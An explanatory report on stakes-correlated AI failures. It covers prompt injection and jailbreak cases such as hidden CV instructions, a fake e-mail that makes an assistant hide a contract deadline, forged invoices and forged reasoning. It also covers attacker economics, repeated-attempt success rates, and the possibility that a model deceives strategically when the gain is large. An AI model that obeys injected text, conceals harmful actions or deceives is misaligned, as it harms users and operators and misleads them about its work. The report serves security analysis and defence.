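# How attackers raise AI failure rates where the stakes are high

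## What it means for AI failures to rise with the stakes

Stakes-correlated failure is a pattern in which an AI system fails more often in cases where failure does more harm. The systems discussed here are assistants and agents built on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants answer questions, while agents also act through software tools, for example by sending e-mail, editing files or moving money. If these systems fail more often when the stakes are high, their average error rate understates the danger.

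Suppose a company uses the same model for two jobs. One deployment summarises recipes from cooking sites, and the other checks incoming invoices against orders and approves payments. After a year, the company finds that the payments assistant failed about eleven times as often per case. Invoices may be harder than recipes, or something in the model's training may make it behave differently when money is involved. It is also possible that the model works identically in both deployments but more people try to deceive the payments assistant, because a forged invoice can earn them money and hardly anyone wants to corrupt a recipe summary.

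### Stakes and failures

The stakes of a case, written *s*, are the harm done if the system fails in that case. The harm might be a spoiled dinner if the system gets a recipe wrong, or the amount billed if it accepts a forged invoice. Stakes differ from what an attacker could gain, since a wrong drug dose may kill a patient without enriching anyone. This difference strongly affects how attackers choose their targets.

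In this report, a failure is any of three events: a false statement to the user, an action that nobody with authority approved, or a missed refusal, where the system does something its developer or operator told it to refuse. A single case can include more than one. For example, an assistant that pays a forged invoice and then reports that every invoice matched its order has taken an unauthorised action and made a false statement about it.

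### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the user. For example, if the operator has limited the recipe assistant to cooking, a user who gets a horoscope from it by asking it to play a fortune-telling chef has jailbroken it, though harmlessly.

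Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, divides the model's input into a system prompt, a user message and data such as documents, web pages and tool output. The model should obey the first two and treat the data only as material to work on. A direct injection is in the user's message. For instance, if the operator asks for plain summaries, a user might paste in a recipe and add a line telling the model to ignore that format and answer in rhyme.

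An indirect injection is an instruction placed in data that an AI system reads. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in his LinkedIn profile asking any LLM that read it to include a recipe for flan in its message. NDTV reported that he then received a recruiter's message containing a job opportunity and a full flan recipe. Mattis did this without access to the recruiting tool, by writing text that the tool would read.

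The boundary between jailbreaking and prompt injection is disputed. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires someone to join untrusted text to a trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters within the model. Who gets hurt matters more here than which label applies. A jailbreaker usually gets the output he asked for, whereas in an indirect injection the attacker is a third party and, as NIST observes, the victim is often the user.

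*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection and explained why a model might follow instructions on a profile page. When an application fetches outside text and gives it to the model, the distinction between data and instructions becomes unclear. The paper found that web page text that was invisible to the human reader could steer the Bing chat assistant that read the page alongside the user.

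Databases once had a similar flaw, known as SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form ran as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says he finds the comparison too comforting. Engineers could fix SQL injection because a database processes commands and data differently, so a properly built query never runs a visitor's text as a command. An LLM has no such division. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, wherever they came from, and David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for telling instructions from data. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) still describes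 trusted and untrusted text as one sequence passing through the same layers of the network.

Developers label the source of each stretch of text with tags that mark it as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these tags work. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations, so the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect. They then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening and found that a passage's style mattered more than its tag. Passages in the style of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's.

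Attacks also succeed more often when this confusion is higher. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but the same researchers also ran an experiment. They took forged reasoning that had worked on models 61% of the time and had another model rephrase it, and when the argument stayed the same but the characteristic style was removed, the success rate fell to 10%.

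This mechanism does not depend on the stakes. The recipe assistant and the payments assistant have the same weakness, but no one may ever bother to exploit it in the recipe assistant.

### The failure rate as a weighted average

Three quantities describe what happens at a given level of stakes:

- *a(s)*, the attacked share: the fraction of cases at stakes *s* in which someone is attacking the system.
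- *b(s)*, the benign failure rate: how often the system fails when nobody is attacking it.
- *v(s)*, the failure rate under attack: how often the system fails when somebody is.

Every case is either attacked or not, so the overall failure rate is

F(s) = (1 − a(s)) · b(s) + a(s) · v(s).

This is bookkeeping, so it holds whatever causes the failures, but it requires keeping *a* and *v* separate. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* draws the matching distinction for injections, between an injected instruction being present in the input and the model following it. Presence counts toward *a*, and whether the model then follows the instruction counts toward *v*.

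Now take the two deployments and give them invented numbers. In both, the model fails in 0.1% of the cases that nobody attacks and in 20% of the cases that somebody does. Attackers turn up in 0.01% of recipe cases and 5% of payment cases. Then

Recipes: 0.9999 × 0.1% + 0.0001 × 20% ≈ 0.10%

Payments: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.10%

The failure rate is roughly eleven times as high for payments as for recipes, even though the model is the same. Attacked cases account for about 2% of the failures among recipes and about 91% among payments. With these values of *b* and *v*, attacked cases produce as many failures as all other cases combined once attackers are present in about one case in 200.

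This result depends heavily on the 20% attack success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 invented scenarios. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 8.5% replaces the 20%, the payments assistant fails about five times as often as the recipe assistant, and with 0.5% it fails only about a fifth more often.

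However, these rates are not field measurements of *v*. Participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information, so the organisers call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. But the rates may also understate the risk, because the denominator includes every clumsy attempt and a real attacker may try the same target many times. The models also date from 2025. When the organisers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

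The method of attack matters as much as the model. In a test where a web page told an agent to upload a secret file, Ye and colleagues found that standard injections worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Adding forged reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70%. So *v* depends on both the system and the attacker, and 20% is a possible value for some pairings and badly wrong for others. The elevenfold figure illustrates how the terms combine, but it is not an estimate of what happens in real payment systems.

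### Three ways to reach the same figures

The illustration changed only *a*, but changing either of the other terms instead could have produced the same two failure rates. The numbers in this table are again invented.

| What differs between the deployments | Recipes | Payments | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked share, *a* | *a* = 0.01%, *b* = 0.1%, *v* = 20% | *a* = 5%, *b* = 0.1%, *v* = 20% | 0.10% → 1.10% |
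| Failure rate under attack, *v* | *a* = 5%, *b* = 0.1%, *v* = 0.14% | *a* = 5%, *b* = 0.1%, *v* = 20% | 0.10% → 1.10% |
| Benign failure rate, *b* | *a* = 0.01%, *b* = 0.1%, *v* = 20% | *a* = 0.01%, *b* = 1.10%, *v* = 20% | 0.10% → 1.10% |

In the first row attackers choose valuable targets. They would do as well against the recipe assistant but have no reason to bother.

In the second row, attackers are equally common in both places but try harder in one. People who attack the recipe assistant type one silly line and leave, while people who go after payments study the system, revise their text when it fails and come back the next day. The model can again be identical, because *v* depends on the attacker's skill and persistence as well as on the system. It also depends on defences, and a company may well guard its payments better than its recipes, which would lower *v* for payments. Extra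 effort noticeably raises the overall failure rate only if a fair number of cases are attacked. If attackers appear in only 0.01% of cases, even attacks that never fail add no more than 0.01 percentage points to that rate.

In the third row, something about the model makes it fail more on high-stakes cases even without an attacker. The model might deceive strategically when it stands to gain, or payment cases might be harder or less like the training data.

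The three causes can operate together, and in a real deployment they probably would. But the last column is the same in every row, so someone who knows only the two overall failure rates cannot tell which row applies. A larger sample would only measure those rates more precisely, and identifying the row requires knowing which cases were attacked.

### Why the cause matters for honesty

Of the failures defined above, false statements invite the most suspicion. An injection can make an assistant give true answers about soup and false ones about money even when the model has nothing to gain, but people who see this pattern will naturally suspect a motive.

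*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a simple case. An employer asks an LLM to summarise a candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. The CV contains an instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, to call this candidate the best fit for the position. If the model complies, the employer gets a recommendation that nobody's judgement supports, in the same confident tone as an honest one. The candidate, not the model, intends to mislead. According to NIST, researchers have already demonstrated attacks with similar effects, in which systems give wrong summaries, repeat answers that the attacker supplied, or leave out sources, often in ways that the user would not notice.

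In 32 of the 41 scenarios in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of what had happened. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mail, and a fake marketing message in the inbox carries the attacker's instructions. The assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and summarizes everything else without mentioning it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also met the concealment requirement. For Claude Opus 4.5, which took such actions far less often, the share was about a quarter. Because the attackers were trying to obtain the concealment, these shares measure how often an outsider can get a model to hide a harmful action, and are poor evidence of how often a model would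 do so unasked.

In the company's payments deployment, the assistant approves a forged invoice and tells the clerk that everything matched. Some weeks later, it happens again. Nothing like this happens in the recipe deployment. A model that weighed the rewards of deception, and deceived only when they were large, could produce this pattern. So could a model with no such goals that processed two invoices with instructions hidden in them. The agent's log of actions might show which explanation is correct, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively, and most users rely on the final reply.

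Hidden instructions do not automatically show that the model was not at fault, either. An investigator who finds them in an invoice knows that the case belongs in *a*, but the assistant might have approved that invoice without them, by mistake or for some reason of its own. To find out, the investigator would have to run the case again with the hidden text removed.

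## How attackers decide which AI systems are worth attacking

In the example of the two deployments, the assumed rate of attack was 5% for payment cases and only 0.01% for recipe cases. Research on the economics of computer crime gives a reason to expect such a gap, because attackers who want money have expenses and ignore targets that would not cover them. Most of this research predates language models and deals with people who have e-mail and bank accounts. It applies to AI systems only by analogy, and the analogy fits some parts of the problem better than others.

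### The profit condition

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley notes that most people ignore most security advice and suffer no regular harm. This is hard to explain if every user faces the determined attacker that security textbooks often describe, who tries every method until one works, so that the defender has to block them all. Herley points out that two billion internet users cannot each have such an attacker. Even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

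So attackers have to choose. Herley's condition for those who want money is that the expected gain must exceed the cost. If *G* is what a successful attack yields, *p* is the chance that an attempt ends with money in the attacker's hands, and *C* is the cost of an attempt, then an attack is worth making when

p · G > C.

The cost includes finding a suitable target, breaking in, and turning the access into money. *p* can't be higher than the failure rate under attack, *v*, and it can be lower because a system can fail without the attacker collecting anything.

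Suppose a forged invoice for $20,000 gets past the payments assistant one time in five, and the bank reverses all but one in twenty of those payments. Then *p* is 1%, and an attempt is worth $200 on average to the attacker. If an attempt costs $50 to prepare, the attack is profitable. But if the bank reverses all but one in a hundred of the payments, the average drops to $40 and the attack loses money, even though the assistant is as easy to fool as before.

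Herley thinks people badly underestimate how hard it is for thieves to collect the money. A bank can reverse most transfers once somebody discovers the fraud, so thieves need "mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. A mule can make one or two transfers before they start to bounce, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. He cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million. The figures are old, but an attacker who gets a model to leak a customer file or run a command has the same difficulty, because they still need a buyer.

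### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

How attackers choose targets depends on how their costs grow with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, costs hardly rise. Spam is the usual example, since a sender with the equipment in place pays almost nothing to reach another million addresses. A targeted attack takes separate effort for each target, such as looking up what a person is working on and writing an e-mail that mentions it.

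Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) reports a talk in which Herley said that with a scalable attack, "you attack everyone as often as possible". Because such attackers don't select targets by value, mass attacks alone make the attacked share, *a(s)*, roughly the same at every level of stakes. If *a(s)* rises with the stakes, the increase must come from attackers who pick their targets.

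Attackers who tailor each message to its target face strong competition from mass mailers. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) describes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million e-mails and brought in $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it brought in, the same budget would pay for 386 hand-made attacks, each taking one hour of minimum-wage work. In an experiment that Herley cites, personalising a phishing e-mail (one that tries to trick the reader into giving something away) raised the share of people who fell for it from 16% to 72%. That is 4.5 times as many, but the spammer in this example reaches about 900,000 times as many people as the targeted attacker.

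The targeted attacker therefore has to get much more out of each victim. Let *N* be the number of people an attacker reaches, *Y* the fraction who succumb, and *V* the average amount taken from each. For the same budget, the targeted attacker (*t*) does at least as well as the mass attacker (*m*) when

Nₜ · Yₜ · Vₜ ≥ Nₘ · Yₘ · Vₘ.

If a mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people as a targeted attacker, and each targeted victim yields 1,000 times as much, targeted attacks have to succeed at least ten times as often to yield as much in total.

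Herley concludes that targeted attackers need value to be both concentrated and visible. They can't single out unusually rich victims if everyone has about the same amount to steal, or if some people have far more but attackers can't tell who they are.

AI deployments probably satisfy the requirement of concentration, since a few agents can move large sums and many only summarise text. It is less clear that they satisfy the requirement of visibility. An outsider can find a company's address for supplier invoices, but cannot easily find out whether a model reads them, which model it is, or how much it may pay without a person's approval. If Herley is right, *a(s)* should follow the gains that attackers can see. A deployment with very high stakes may then attract few attacks because hardly anyone outside the company knows about it.

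### Why rich targets can be bad targets

Herley calls a target viable if an attack on it would succeed and pay. Attackers cannot observe this directly, so they guess from signs such as a person's address, job or employer. These guesses get worse very quickly as viable targets become rarer.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of a million potential targets is viable, and that a sign appears in 9,000 of the 10,000 viable targets and about 1,000 of the 990,000 others. An attacker who goes after every target with the sign picks a viable one 90% of the time. If only 1 in 100,000 is viable, the million includes ten viable targets. A sign that is just as informative appears in nine of those ten and about 1,010 of the others, so the attacker is right in 9 cases out of 1,019, or about 0.9% of the time.

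Herley gives 0.09% for this example, about ten times too low. He uses an approximation in which the chance of finding a viable target is proportional to how common such targets are, so making them a thousand times rarer cuts the chance from 90% to 0.09%. The approximation works only when the chance is small to begin with, and 90% is not small. The exact form of Bayes' theorem, which he prints just above the approximation, gives 0.88%. His argument still holds, because the same information that gave the attacker a 90% chance of success when viable targets were more common now leaves odds of more than 100 to 1 against it.

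An attacker needs very good information to pick out viable targets when they are rare. If 1 target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, he has to find a sign that is about 500 times as common among viable targets as among the others. By figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even though doctors have had decades of data to work with. An attacker starting out has almost no data, and he has to find victims to learn how to recognize them.

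Wealth is often a poor sign of whether an attack will make money, even though rich targets are easy to identify. "Rich does not mean viable," writes Herley in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* A thief who captures a billionaire's bank password gains nothing without a way to make an irreversible transfer. Similarly, an AI agent that works with a company's main bank account may be worthless to a thief if it can only draft payments for someone else to send.

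In the same paper, Herley calculates when attacking every target is profitable. If 1% of targets are viable, the net gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Fraudsters who have to correspond at length with each target rarely get such a ratio, so they need a way to narrow the field. Herley argues that this is why they tell a story about a Nigerian fortune. Most people find the story ridiculous and delete the e-mail, which leaves the scammer to spend time only on the few who reply and are therefore more promising.

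Attackers may be able to filter AI systems with even less effort, by using a harmless hidden instruction to test whether a system obeys text written by strangers. Cameron Mattis's request for a flan recipe showed that a recruiting tool did. An attacker could place similar instructions in many pages and messages with little effort, then concentrate on the systems that respond. A response would remove much of the uncertainty in Herley's calculation, though it would not reveal how much money the system controls.

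### Harm to the victim and profit to the attacker

The profit condition includes the attacker's gain, *G*, but not the stakes, *s*. Profit-seekers will attack high-stakes cases more often only if *G* rises with *s*, and the two can differ greatly.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied AI agents that trade shares based on news. Their attacker posts a false report, such as the arrest of a company's chief executive, somewhere the agent will read it. The report contains no instruction, so this is not prompt injection. The agent treats the report as evidence, as its owner wants it to treat news, and it is debatable whether the resulting trade counts as unauthorised. On an agent built around GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive older model, false information changed the trading decision in 62% of attempts, while injected instructions did so in 14%. The more capable GPT-5 changed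 its decision in 45% of tests with five of the strongest attacks.

The study's summary of costs and benefits lists about $16,000 of forced orders and about $10 of attacker profit per agent, a ratio of about 1,600 to 1. Neither figure is a measurement of harm or profit.

The $16,000 is the value of the shares the agent orders, not the amount the owner loses. It depends on the assumption that each simulated account had $10,000 of its own money and could borrow another $10,000. The agents committed about 80% of that total. Wang and Saxena tested the effect on the accounts by replaying two months of real prices for six stocks. A single false report raised the final result by an average of $30 when it pushed the agent to buy and $125 when it pushed the agent to sell, which is small compared with ordinary price movements. Repeated false good news left the accounts $1,309 ahead on average because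 most of those shares happened to rise, and one stock accounted for much of the gain. Repeated false bad news cost them $309. In every case, the owners lost control over their risk. Repeated false good news increased the largest fall from an account's peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points.

The $10 figure has even weaker support. It comes from a rough estimate that an order of this size moves the price of a thinly traded share enough to cost the buyer $5 to $20. For the larger companies in the price replay, that range is an upper bound. To collect the money, an attacker would have to trade ahead of the agents, which takes capital, a brokerage account and speed. The attacker in the study has none of these and can only post messages, so he gains nothing from the forced orders. The study gives good reason to believe that an attacker's profit can be much smaller than the sums his attack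 affects, but it does not establish how much smaller.

A false report is worth more to an attacker when many trading agents read it. Its text costs less than a cent to generate, and an additional reader costs nothing. If the $10 estimate held for each of 10,000 agents, one post would be worth $100,000 to someone equipped to trade on it. The attacker does have to tailor the report to a company, since reports about one company changed decisions about another only 7% of the time, but every agent that trades the company's shares can read the same report.

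Many small accounts can be a better target than one large account. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) model the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. They note that a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to break than one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper. By the same reasoning, a popular assistant with modest stakes could attract more attackers than a specialised medical system that only one hospital uses.

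### Applicants, claimants and customers

Some ordinary users of an AI system have a motive to deceive it. A customer may want a refund, a patient may want an insurer to cover a treatment, or an applicant may want a job. They already know where the system is, and if they succeed, the money or the decision comes to them through the normal channel. They therefore avoid two of the obstacles that hold back Herley's attackers, finding a target and turning access into money. Their remaining work is to change what they submit.

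Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. A player called Contestant knows the rule and can change an input *x* into some other input *y* at a cost *c(x, y)*. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. If the rule already accepts *x*, Contestant does nothing. If it rejects *x*, Contestant looks for the cheapest *y* that it would accept and makes the change when

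c(x, y) < 2.

One example is a school that notices that pupils do better when their parents own many books, and starts to use the number of books in admissions. Books are cheap, so parents can fill an attic with ones that nobody reads. The school then accepts children it would have rejected if their parents hadn't bought the extra books. Besides the price, an attacker has to consider whether changing the input would defeat its purpose. A spammer could make a message look harmless by deleting the link to malicious software, but then there would be little point in sending it.

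This model assumes that acceptance is worth the same to everyone, so it does not predict more manipulation where the stakes are higher. Predicting that requires replacing the fixed value of 2 with a gain *G* that varies from case to case. Suppose that doctoring a photograph to show a damaged parcel costs a customer $15 in time and worry. That is worth doing for a $400 refund but not for a $10 one. A system that judges every photograph by the same standard would then approve a larger share of false claims for expensive goods than for cheap ones.

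Medical billing can work the same way. Suppose an insurer processes claims with a model that approves a higher payment when a clinic describes the same examination in different words. The clinic gains from using the better-paid description on every claim, and gains most where the difference in payment is largest. It doesn't have to break into any system and may not think of itself as attacking the insurer.

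In refunds and billing, the claimant gains roughly what the payer loses. *G* and *s* are therefore nearly equal, whereas in the trading study they are far apart. This makes refunds and billing the setting where the profit condition most clearly predicts that attacks rise with the stakes. However, large claims may get closer scrutiny, which raises the cost of a convincing fake. The model also assumes that claimants know the exact rule. They seldom do, although Hardt and colleagues point out that people can often infer a rule from its decisions.

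Some changes people make in response to a rule are honest. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) considers applicants who obtain a certificate or take a preparation course and may become better qualified as a result. An applicant's case belongs in the attacked share only if the applicant changes the system's input without changing the facts the system is meant to assess.

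### Attackers who do not want money

Carlini and colleagues list other reasons people attack computers. Curiosity led to the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet. In 1996, hackers with a political message changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". Other attackers want to disrupt a service, steal trade secrets, or study and disable another country's infrastructure.

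Comparing dollars earned with dollars spent predicts very little about attackers who do not want money. Their job is also easier in one respect, because, as Herley observes, they have often succeeded as soon as they get in. He discusses the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account. Herley doubts that they could have made much money from what they had, so a profit-seeking attacker would probably have left Honan alone.

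The profit condition can still hold for attackers who don't want money if *G* stands for whatever the attacker values. But it then becomes nearly impossible to test, because no one else can observe how much a stranger values a joke or a secret. It can still suggest which systems some attackers would target. A saboteur wants to do harm, so his *G* rises with *s*, and he might attack a drug-dosing system that offers a thief nothing. Someone who jailbreaks assistants for fun may enjoy the recipe assistant as much as the payments assistant, and so adds to the attacked share where the stakes are low. Herley leaves it to future research to find out which targets are most exposed to such attackers.

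### When tailoring becomes cheap

The argument that attackers are selective depends on human effort being expensive. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Herley observe that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but that learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. A language model can read people's public posts and write each person a tailored message. If that makes it cheap to treat every target individually, the distinction between mass and targeted attacks starts to disappear.

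Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have so far had to choose between putting a large effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, and using the same crude attack on millions of people. They think LLMs could let attackers combine the two approaches, bringing targeted attacks to people and systems that were never worth the effort before.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that having a model write a phishing e-mail tailored to its recipient cost between $0.002 and $0.004, at the prices of older models such as GPT-4o. In Herley's example, an hour of human effort on each target cost about $7.25, roughly two thousand to four thousand times as much. Tailoring by model is still too expensive for mass spam. Each message in the campaign Herley describes earned $0.000008, so even if tailoring raised that by a factor of 4.5, it would add less than $0.00003 per message, around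 a hundredth of what it cost. But at those prices, tailoring can pay for a great many targets who would never have justified an hour of human work.

The table applies this reasoning to three AI deployments, with invented numbers. The average gain, *p · G*, accounts for failed attempts.

| Cost of one attack | Recipe assistant (average gain $0.001) | Refund assistant (average gain $1) | Payments assistant (average gain $200) |
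|---|---|---|---|
| $50, skilled work by hand | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |
| $0.50, automated tailoring | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
| $0.0001, mass attack | Pays | Pays | Pays |

When the cost of an attack falls from $50 to $0.50, attackers start targeting refunds, and the difference between refunds and payments shrinks. But the difference between refunds and recipes grows, because neither was worth attacking at $50. So cheaper attacks weaken the link between stakes and attacks first among the more valuable deployments, and the link disappears only when an attack costs almost nothing. In reality, attackers differ in skill and expenses, so the boundaries would be much less sharp than in the table.

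*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) similarly predicts that language models will make smaller victims profitable for criminal gangs that lock files and demand payment. According to the paper, the average payout had passed $2 million by 2025, as gangs concentrated on prominent victims. In the paper's prototype, a language model carries out the attack for about $0.70 per run in model fees. The prototype shows that the model's share of the cost is low, but not what gangs will do, and the fees don't include the work of collecting a ransom.

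Carlini and colleagues tested whether obscure software would still be safe by having a model examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for $270 in total. The model reported possible weaknesses in 54, and the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. That comes to $90 per serious flaw, not counting the checking. The researchers considered this too expensive for real attackers in the spring of 2025 but expected the price to fall. They noted that GPT-4o-mini was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in e-mails, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. Browser extensions are not AI deployments, but little-known AI agents have been protected in the same way, because studying one would cost an attacker more than it could return.

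Attackers may not spread out as far as their falling costs allow, for two reasons. First, cheaper e-mails don't produce more money mules, so collecting the money may remain as hard as ever. Second, Herley observes that once an attack becomes easy to repeat, many people repeat it and competition lowers the returns, as seems to have happened with hijacked computers and stolen passwords. If anyone can trick refund assistants for fifty cents, the average gain of $1 in the table may not last.

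*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) concludes that industry reports cannot reliably show whether even ordinary phishing is becoming more or less targeted, because some count complaints to the FBI while others count confirmed security incidents.

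## How more attempts turn into more failures

The profit condition determines whether an attack is worth starting. After a failed attempt, an attacker has more reason to try again when the potential gain is larger. If more attempts make success more likely, the failure rate under attack, *v*, can rise with the attacker's gain even when the model treats every case alike.

### The chance of at least one success

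Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500.

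Real attempts are rarely independent, partly because targets differ. If half of all payments assistants never accepted a forged invoice and the other half accepted one 2% of the time, the average would still be 1%. But 100 attempts on each assistant would succeed at least once against 43% of them instead of 63%, and more attempts could not raise that figure above 50%. Whenever *p* varies between targets, using the average in the formula overstates the share of targets against which repeated attempts succeed.

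Attackers also learn, which has the opposite effect. Someone who sees how an assistant responded to the first forged invoice can write a better second one, so *p* may rise as the attack goes on. If it does, the formula understates the danger. Which effect is larger depends on the system and on how much the attacker can see.

### How long an attacker keeps trying

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a larger prize can lead to more failures. An attacker pays $1 per attempt and stops as soon as one succeeds. He doesn't know the system's failure rate *p*, but he has a rough idea of how *p* varies across such systems, described by a Beta(1, 99) distribution with a mean of 1%. About one system in seven fails more than 2% of the time, and about one in ten fails less than 0.1% of the time.

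Each failure is evidence that the attacker has picked one of the harder systems, so he lowers his estimate of *p*. For this distribution, Bayes' theorem gives a simple result. After *k* failures, the estimate is

1 / (100 + k).

It is as if he had begun with a record of one success in 100 attempts and added each new failure to the total. After *k* failures, the next attempt at a prize of *G* dollars is worth G / (100 + k) dollars to him on average, and he makes it only if that is more than the $1 it costs. He therefore continues while *k* is less than G − 100. For a prize of $110, he stops after ten attempts because the eleventh would return exactly $1 on average.

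The attacker needs to look only one attempt ahead here. His estimate can only fall after a failure, so if the next attempt isn't worth making, neither is any later one.

To find his chance of success, multiply the chances that each attempt fails. The first fails with probability 99/100, the second with probability 100/101, the third with probability 101/102, and so on. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves

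chance that all *n* attempts fail = 99 / (99 + n).

| Prize | Maximum attempts | Average amount spent | Chance of success | Chance of success if *p* is exactly 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 10 | $10 | 9% | 10% |
| $200 | 100 | $69 | 50% | 63% |
| $1,000 | 900 | $229 | 90% | over 99.9% |

The last column is for the same system in all three rows, with a true *p* of 1% that the attacker still doesn't know. The system nearly always resists the attack when the prize is $110, because the attacker gives up after ten failed attempts. It nearly always fails when the prize is $1,000, because the attacker is willing to make up to 900 attempts.

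The increase in the table is gradual because attackers don't know whether they are close to success or wasting their money. An attacker who knew that *p* was 1% would ignore any prize below $100 and keep trying for any larger prize until he succeeded. A fixed budget, or a limit on how many times anyone can try, would also make attackers stop.

Only the ratio of the prize to the cost of an attempt matters. If each attempt cost $10, the same three chances would apply to prizes of $1,100, $2,000 and $10,000. The prize is the attacker's gain, so high stakes alone do not make an attacker who seeks profit persistent.

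The effect of this persistence on the failure rate depends on what counts as a case. If every attempt is a separate forged invoice, each one is a case, and a persistent attacker mainly raises the attacked share, *a*. The failure rate per attacked case falls as the prize grows, from about 0.96% at $110 to 0.39% at $1,000, because the longest series of attempts are made against the systems that are hardest to fool. But the company loses money more often. With one such attacker for every 1,000 genuine invoices, and no other errors, successful forgeries make up about 0.009% of all cases at the lower prize and 0.073% at the higher one.

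If the attacker can practise on his own copy of the assistant, he can instead send the company only the invoice that worked. That one forged invoice has a high chance of success, and all of the effort shows up in *v*. The company's records would show a single attack, but not how many rehearsals came before it.

### What repeated attempts achieve in tests

Developers and academics have measured how success grows with the number of attempts. In the tests described here, the experimenters set the number of attempts and did not allow more for more valuable targets. The results are therefore evidence about how failures change with effort, but the claim that attackers try harder when the prize is larger remains an inference from the economics.

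Some of the figures come from Anthropic's system cards, its reports on pre-release model tests. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong prompt injection succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reports that when the next model, Opus 4.6, operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards, and the rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts. For two later models, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a test of indirect injection with up to 15 attempts.

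The last column of this table applies the formula for independent attempts to the success rate of a single attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Number of repeated attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
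| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Every measured figure is below the calculated one. This is probably because some test scenarios are far easier to attack than others, so attacks on the easy ones succeed early and further attempts go into the hard ones. Even so, Opus 5 is ten times as likely to fail at least once in 15 attempts as in one.

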